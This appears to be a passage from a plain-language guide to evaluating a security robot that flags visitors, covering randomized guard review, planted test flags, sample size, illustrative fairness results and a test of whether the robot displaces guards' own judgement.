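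2. Have an independent panel decide, before anyone runs the robot, which scripts justify a stop. The panel must state its standard, for example that a late hour alone is not a reason.
3. Run the robot alone on the recordings, and count everyone it flags or misses.
4. Assign guards at random either to judge the visits alone or to review the robot's decisions under normal working conditions, with the usual screen, caseload and time.
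5. Plant extra unjustified flags of a known kind among the robot's real ones. Tell guards that tests take place, but not which flags are planted.
6. For each group, calculate how many unjustified flags the guards rejected, how many justified flags they rejected and who was stopped in the end.

The test should also count justified flags, because guards could otherwise pass by rejecting everything. The planted flags should be rare, since guards who expect an error in every second case will be more alert than they are on an ordinary night. The maker needs about 170 unjustified flags from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if guards really correct 60% of those on group B but only 45% of those on group A. It would need more if a few guards reviewed most of the flags.

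These invented results, without the planted flags, show why the maker should report all three arrangements:

| | Harmless visitors stopped, group A | Harmless visitors stopped, group B | Intruders let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 80 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 |
| Guards alone | 50 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 30 of 100 |
| Guards with the robot | 44 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 28 of 100 |

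The gap between the groups was 10 people when guards worked alone, 40 with the robot alone, and 24 when guards and the robot worked together. A salesperson could truthfully claim that the guards reduce the robot's gap, even though buying the robot would make treatment less equal. Buying it would also mean fewer wrongful stops for both groups and slightly fewer intruders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the buyer values equality between groups, and the maker should ask the buyer before anyone sees the results.

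With a small addition, the test could also provide some evidence about moral agency. The maker could film pairs of visits that differ in one morally important detail. In one version, a man without a pass is carrying medicine for a sick resident, and in the other he is carrying nothing. Guards who use their own judgement should treat the two differently even when the robot flags both. If guards working alone notice the medicine and guards working with the robot don't, the robot is keeping them from using the judgement the company hired them to use.

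The maker should repeat the test after a year of use and after any change to the robot's software, because guards who have learned where one version makes mistakes may trust the next version in cases it gets wrong.
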